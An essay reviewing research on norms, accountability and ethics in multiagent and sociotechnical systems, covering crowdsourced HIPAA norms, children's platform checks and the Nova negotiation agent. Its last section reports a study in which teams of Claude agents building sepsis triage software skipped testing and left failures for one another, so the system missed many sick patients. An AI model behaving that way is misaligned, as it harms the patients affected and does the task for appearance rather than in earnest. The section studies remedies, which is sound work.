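Writing norms for 40 breaches by hand is slow. Guo, Kafalı and colleagues (2019), in *Çorba*, tried paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to extract the norms from 38 breach reports and the related HIPAA clauses. The 80 workers did not need to know what a norm was. For each breach they answered ordinary questions, each of which corresponded to one part of a norm:

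- What action would have prevented the breach? (consequent)
- Who should have taken it? (subject)
- In what circumstances? (antecedent)
- Who was affected? (object)

Two of the authors graded the answers from 0 to 1. In a pilot, workers with a good record on the site averaged 0.71. Many had trouble with the question about circumstances, so Guo and colleagues asked them to imagine being the responsible person and to begin their answer with "when" or "if". The average for that question rose from 0.50 across all pilot workers to 0.77 in the final study, and the overall average rose to 0.81. The new wording probably helped, but it's unclear how much, because Guo and colleagues had also raised the maximum bonus and become stricter about rejecting workers. Workers who had never read legal text did about as well as those who had.

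The same two authors combined the usable answers into 60 norms, some of which are more specific than the law. One HIPAA clause directs organizations to implement ways to encrypt and decrypt health information. A worker who read about a lost flash drive proposed encrypting every flash drive that holds such information, which a developer could act on immediately.

Other norms are less useful. A trainee pharmacist at a Florida hospital lost an unencrypted drive with information about 586 babies, and one norm drawn from the report of this breach prohibits employees from losing portable devices that contain patients' information. This makes it clear whom to blame, but people rarely choose to lose a drive. Another norm from the same report commits the hospital to training its employees in data protection, which the hospital can at least choose to do.

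*Çorba* also casts some doubt on the 65% figure. Guo and colleagues showed workers five HIPAA clauses for each breach, including the one the 2017 study had identified as the most relevant. On a scale from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (exactly the case), workers gave that clause an average of 2.7 and the other four, chosen at random, an average of 2.3. For some breaches, they preferred a different clause. The workers may have been poor judges of the law, but Guo and colleagues say they have no legal expertise themselves and didn't ask a lawyer to check the matches. If the 2017 study paired breaches with the wrong clauses, some of the gaps it reported may not be real.

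### Checking children's platforms against a code

In *Age Appropriate Design*, Franqueira, Annor and Kafali (2022) checked TikTok, Twitch and YouTube Kids against a code from the UK's data protection regulator on services that children are likely to use. They covered 13 of the code's 15 criteria, mostly by reading the platforms' own policies and help pages, and opened accounts where the documents were unclear. They did the check by hand, without formal norms or a similarity score.

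All three platforms relied on users to state their age or year of birth. TikTok turned away anyone who entered an age under 13, but a child could reinstall the app and try again. YouTube Kids added a multiplication question for parents but allowed unlimited attempts.

Some criteria were too vague for a clear verdict. The code makes recommendations about parental controls only for services that offer them. Twitch offered none, so it is hard to say that it broke this part of the code. In Kafalı's terms, the rule resembles a commitment whose antecedent the platform can prevent from ever becoming true by not offering controls. Writing the rule as a norm would expose the loophole, though the regulator would still have to decide whether to require the controls.

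There is some evidence that platforms respond to such a code. Children and Screens, an organization that studies children's use of digital media, documents 91 product and policy changes across major platforms after the UK code, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the code caused them. Age checks seem to have changed less. When interface, a European policy think tank, tested eight services popular with minors, including TikTok, Twitch and YouTube, all still let new users declare their own age.

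## How norms are meant to make agents ethical

An agent may "correctly follow an unethical directive", as Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) put it in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*. Suppose a hospital's administration prohibits physicians from telling patients about surgical errors. Every physician might obey, and a model checker might confirm that the prohibition meets the administration's requirements, but patients would be worse off. *Revani* and *Desen* can't detect this problem, because they take the requirements as given.

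Kafalı's work on negotiation comes closest to this problem. *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) lets the parties to a system negotiate its norms, with each party trying to promote its own values. A value is something a stakeholder cares about, such as privacy or patient safety. The aim is to find norms that every party accepts, and these aren't necessarily ethical.

### Negotiating a norm

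In Nova, each requirement serves a value. A hospital's administration wants physicians to treat patients because it values patient safety. Its legal department wants physicians to keep information confidential because it values privacy, and a government agency wants access to records because it values national security.

Each party has a software agent that negotiates for it and has a list of how particular facts affect the party's values. For example, written consent is better than verbal consent for privacy, because it stays on record, but worse for patient safety, because it is harder to get in an emergency. When the agent receives an offer, it can change who the norm applies to, the norm's antecedent or consequent, or its type, such as from an authorization to a prohibition.

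The agent also gives each value a weight, and the weights sum to 1. To score a change, it adds the weights of the values that the change promotes and subtracts the weights of those it harms. Suppose the hospital considers narrowing an authorization from a whole government agency to a single officer:

`score = weight of privacy − weight of national security`

If the hospital weights privacy at 0.7 and national security at 0.3, the change scores 0.4. The government agency would score it −0.4 if its weights were the reverse. Each agent starts with offers that suit its own party and makes concessions as the deadline approaches.

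Aydoğan and colleagues illustrate this with a negotiation over patients' records, inspired by the dispute between Apple and the FBI:

1. The government agency asks for unconditional access: `a(government_agency, hospital, true, access_records)`.
2. The hospital turns the authorization into a prohibition: `p(government_agency, hospital, true, access_records)`.
3. The agency turns it back into an authorization but accepts a condition: `a(government_agency, hospital, national_security_case, access_records)`.
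4. The hospital narrows the subject to one role: `a(government_officer, hospital, national_security_case, access_records)`.

Neither side started with the final norm, and both made concessions. The hospital may have gained less than it seems, because an authorization makes it accountable for letting the officer in but doesn't forbid anyone else from looking. Taken literally, the final norm protects privacy only if the hospital adds a prohibition on all other access, or a lock. Nova allows offers with several norms, but its experiment covered only negotiations over a single norm.

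### Sixteen students against a negotiating agent

In the experiment, 16 computer science students played the government agency, and software played the hospital. Seven students had the challenging target of unrestricted access to records. The other nine only needed an agreement that let a single officer get access after presenting a national security case. Each student had five minutes to negotiate with Nova and five with a baseline agent, which conceded one step at a time regardless of the time left.

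Social welfare is the average of the hospital's and the government's scores for the outcome. Effect size is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for small samples. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Challenging target (Nova, baseline) | Effect size | Easier target (Nova, baseline) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
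| Social welfare (0–1) | 0.50, 0.28 | 1.07 | 0.50, 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Number of rounds | 8.71, 11.00 | 0.61 | 8.56, 9.78 | 0.23 |
| Rating of the agreement (0–10) | 6.43, 3.71 | 0.71 | 7.78, 4.56 | 1.09* |
| Collaboration (1–7) | 4.50, 3.21 | 0.83 | 4.78, 3.33 | 0.82* |
| Transparency (1–7) | 4.86, 4.71 | 0.07 | 4.78, 4.00 | 0.48* |

Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that Nova reaches better agreements faster, although the differences in welfare, while large, are not statistically significant (p = 0.08 and 0.09), and those in speed are far from it. The only significant results come from the students' own ratings in the group with the easier target.

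Nova's agreements may not have been better than the baseline's. Three students in each group failed to reach any agreement with the baseline. If those failures were scored as zero, the baseline's successful negotiations averaged about 0.49 and 0.50, almost the same as Nova's score. Nova's advantage would then be that it reached agreement more often.

The instructions also had every student face Nova before the baseline. Practice might have helped the students against the baseline, and fatigue might have lowered their ratings of it. The experiment can't separate such effects from the quality of the agents.

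### Who is missing from the negotiation

The negotiation is about patients' records, but no patient takes part. The hospital represents the interest in privacy, and the welfare score counts only the hospital and the government. Many negotiations with the baseline ended in a prohibition or in no agreement, while most of those with Nova ended in an authorization for the government. A patient who wants to keep her records private might well prefer the baseline's results.

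Including patients in the negotiation would help, and Nova's protocol can handle more than two parties. An offer succeeds only if every party accepts it, so patients would have a veto. But a veto is of little use to someone who needs an agreement, such as a patient who needs treatment. Averaging the parties' scores can also hide a bad deal for the weaker side, since scores of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same welfare as two scores of 0.5.

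Murukannaiah and colleagues offer a partial answer. They distinguish stakeholders, who have an interest in a system, from principals, who also make decisions in it. When staff transfer a patient, the nurse and the physician are principals but the patient generally isn't. When designers specify the system, they should still ask what patients value, and they should choose an "ethical posture" for it, such as maximizing total welfare or minimizing disparities between people. A designer who wanted to minimize disparities would choose equal scores over the 0.9 and 0.1 deal.

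A simulation in Singh's slides, *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems*, gives some idea of what this could achieve. Personal agents decided with whom to share their users' locations. In one example, Frank has promised to share his location with his mother but is visiting an aunt who wants privacy, so his agent tells only his mother. In a simulated society with mixed attitudes to privacy, the worst-off person in each interaction scored an average of 0.77 when agents weighed everyone's preferences, compared with 0.58 when agents considered only their own users. The best-off person's score fell only slightly, from 1.79 to 1.72, but the agents already had numbers for what everybody wanted.

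Even a negotiation that included everyone might produce unethical norms, because the parties could share a prejudice against someone who arrives later. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics* that eliciting stakeholders' values isn't enough to guarantee that a machine ethics system is correct.

### Judging the system instead of the agent

Chopra and Singh, two of the researchers whose vocabulary Kafalı uses, give a more explicit account of ethics. In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (2018), they argue that researchers should ask whether a whole sociotechnical system is ethical. Their example is Jean Valjean in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who steals bread to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, but so is letting the family starve. Chopra and Singh blame the society that left Valjean without a good choice, and they decline to judge him.

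They define a system as ethical at a given time, relative to a given set of values, if and only if its outcomes align with those values at that time. Norms are only a means to good outcomes. The hospital that hides surgical errors is therefore unethical by patients' values, even if nobody breaks a norm. It may still be ethical by its administration's values, and the definition provides no way to choose between the two verdicts. Singh calls the definition relativist.

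Accountability is central to this view because it requires people to explain themselves, and an explanation may show that a norm should change. Suppose a nurse gives a dying patient a controlled drug without the required prescription. Chopra and Singh hold that the nurse must explain the decision, which a penalty alone would not require, and may even earn praise for it.

They also separate accountability from tracing who did what. A patient can hold a hospital accountable for a leak even if nobody can identify the attacker, although the hospital has to learn about the leak. This makes it easier to satisfy Kafalı's definition of safety, under which nothing bad happens without someone being held to account.

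Machine ethics usually starts with the individual machine. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik describe the field as an effort to enable autonomous systems to uphold the ethical, legal and societal norms of their environment. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) discuss one method in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, which is to add a "governor" that assesses a robot's options and discards the less ethical ones.

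*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) addresses situations in which a machine must decide whether to obey a rule. According to Chopra and Singh, it provides a language for stating and ranking ethical requirements, along with techniques for verifying that an agent always selects the most ethical plan. For example, a hospital robot might be required to avoid injuring patients and to keep diagnoses confidential, with injury ranked as worse than disclosure. A proof could show that the robot reveals a diagnosis only when every other plan would injure a patient, but it wouldn't show whether the ranking is right or who is accountable for it.

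Chopra and Singh consider this focus on single agents too narrow and call surveys about ethical dilemmas "little more than parlor games". That seems too dismissive. Better norms might make dilemmas rarer, but the robot still has to act when two norms conflict, and holding someone accountable afterward doesn't help it decide how.

The two approaches can also support each other. *Desen* assumes that parties comply with their norms. Verifying a software agent's choices could justify that assumption for that agent. Murukannaiah and colleagues similarly propose checking both the system and the agents within it.

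### Which ethical claims are Kafalı's

Murukannaiah and colleagues begin with a description of a sociotechnical system that they adapt from Kafalı's work on *Revani*. They keep its two tiers but move agents from the social tier to the technical tier. In their 2020 paper, the social tier contains the people and organizations that the agents act for.

Kafalı did not co-write the 2020 paper, so its main ethical proposals, including ethical postures and agents that accumulate a form of guilt when they disregard other people's values, shouldn't be attributed to him. Chopra and Singh's definition of an ethical system isn't his either. He did develop another of the paper's proposals, negotiation over values, with Aydoğan, Singh and others in *Nova*. *Nova* makes the more modest claim that its framework supports transparency, because people can trace the steps of a negotiation, and accountability,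 because norms specify who answers to whom.

### Objections to relying on norms

People write norms in advance, so the norms can miss new situations. Chopra and Singh describe a carmaker that listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements. No norm forbids this, but it harms the passengers' privacy. Chopra and Singh reply that stakeholders must keep revising the norms. In another example, a lender's algorithm doesn't use race but rejects creditworthy Black applicants. A regulator calls the lender to account, finds no violation and clears it of blame. The regulator then tightens the rules against discrimination and makes lenders report outcomes every quarter. This is a reasonable way to prevent a repeat, but it doesn't help applicants who have already lost a house.

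Values are also hard to write down. In Nova, someone must specify how each fact affects each value, and the results can be crude. One of its example rules bars physicians from opening the records of patients they aren't treating. Nova classifies this rule as harmful to patient safety because access to records generally promotes safety. Yet a physician who isn't treating a patient would rarely make that patient safer by reading the record.

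Asking people directly may not work either. Murukannaiah and colleagues point out that answers to hypothetical moral questions don't predict what people do, and that preferences depend on context. In their example, a visually impaired man named Charlie is willing to give up privacy for safety when he travels alone, so his agent sends friends pictures of his surroundings. He doesn't need to make that trade when a trusted friend is with him. They suggest that agents learn values by observing behavior and people's reactions to it. That would capture some of the context, but behavior is an imperfect guide too. A patient who signs a consent form without reading it may still care about privacy.

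A third objection is that blaming a machine achieves nothing. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, argue that nobody gives a driverless car direct instructions, so a court can't simply treat its owner as the only responsible party. In their view, any agent with a degree of autonomy takes on a degree of responsibility. They separate four questions that "blame" tends to run together:

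- Could the agent have prevented the outcome? (responsibility)
- Did it know how to? (blameworthiness)
- Did it fail at a task that someone had assigned to it? (accountability)
- Did it knowingly break a norm that carries a sanction? (sanctionability)

These distinctions are useful for working out what went wrong in a crash. But in one example, a vehicle that hits a pedestrian incurs a $100,000 sanction, which a person or company would have to pay because the vehicle has no money.

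Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, avoid this difficulty by treating an agent and its principal as a pair. The principal answers for what the pair does and becomes more accountable as the agent becomes more autonomous, so the principal can't use the agent's autonomy as an excuse. This approach leaves open how to divide accountability when the owner, the manufacturer and the software developer all have some control.

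### When values and norms drift apart

Ajmeri and Singh, two of Kafalı's regular coauthors, cowrote the 2026 paper, but Kafalı did not. It is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Ajmeri and colleagues say that a system is in "value-norm equilibrium" when its norms align with its members' values. A mask rule that most passengers ignore is a sign of misalignment, as is a vaccination requirement that stays in force after the pandemic ends.

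To restore the balance, an organization can revise its norms, or its members can reconsider their values. Ajmeri and colleagues want to measure misalignment to decide when to do either. They acknowledge that there is no common way yet to represent norms and values, so values remain hard to encode. Timing is also a problem, because norms become irrelevant if they change too slowly, but people can't coordinate if norms change too quickly.

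An equilibrium between values and norms can also be unethical. If patients came to accept that hospitals hide surgical errors, values and norms would align and the practice would continue. Ajmeri and colleagues partly anticipate this, saying that some disobedience may be desirable and that measures of misalignment should account for minority values. But an organization that can influence its members' values would find it easier to get them to accept a bad rule than to fix it.

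### A test with teams of AI agents

Some recent evidence bears on whether assigning responsibility changes how AI agents behave. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that groups of AI agents were better than single agents at achieving business goals across 12 tasks, but less aligned. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

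In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. The average cost would then be at least $1,445, so no design could meet both goals.

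In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and setup about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

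Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and differences in these three behaviors accounted for 84% of that advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models tested, labeled the behaviors. It had each run's result beforehand, which could have biased its labels, though it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. On the recommender task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

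The most effective remedies on the sepsis task were as follows.

| Change to the team | Average gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| One coder becomes safety lead | 26 points |
| Manager writes a safety specification | 15 points |
| Both | 32 points |

The combination was the most reliable on both software tasks. The specification alone helped inconsistently, and seemed to make agents more cautious without making them take more responsibility. In ten consulting tasks, where an AI judge scored the ethics of written proposals, an independent ethics lead also helped on the model with a clear gap.

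Several other ways of assigning responsibility did not work reliably. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap, which fits Kafalı's insistence on naming who is accountable. But requiring coders to report concerns to the manager failed too, even though this also made one named agent responsible. The safety lead, by contrast, had both a duty to check the whole system and the authority to change any part of it.

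One could write the lead's role as a commitment to the manager, but the teams had no formal norms and the study didn't examine what happens when one agent calls another to account, so it doesn't test Kafalı's framework. It does support giving a particular agent responsibility and the power to act on it, at least for Claude models.
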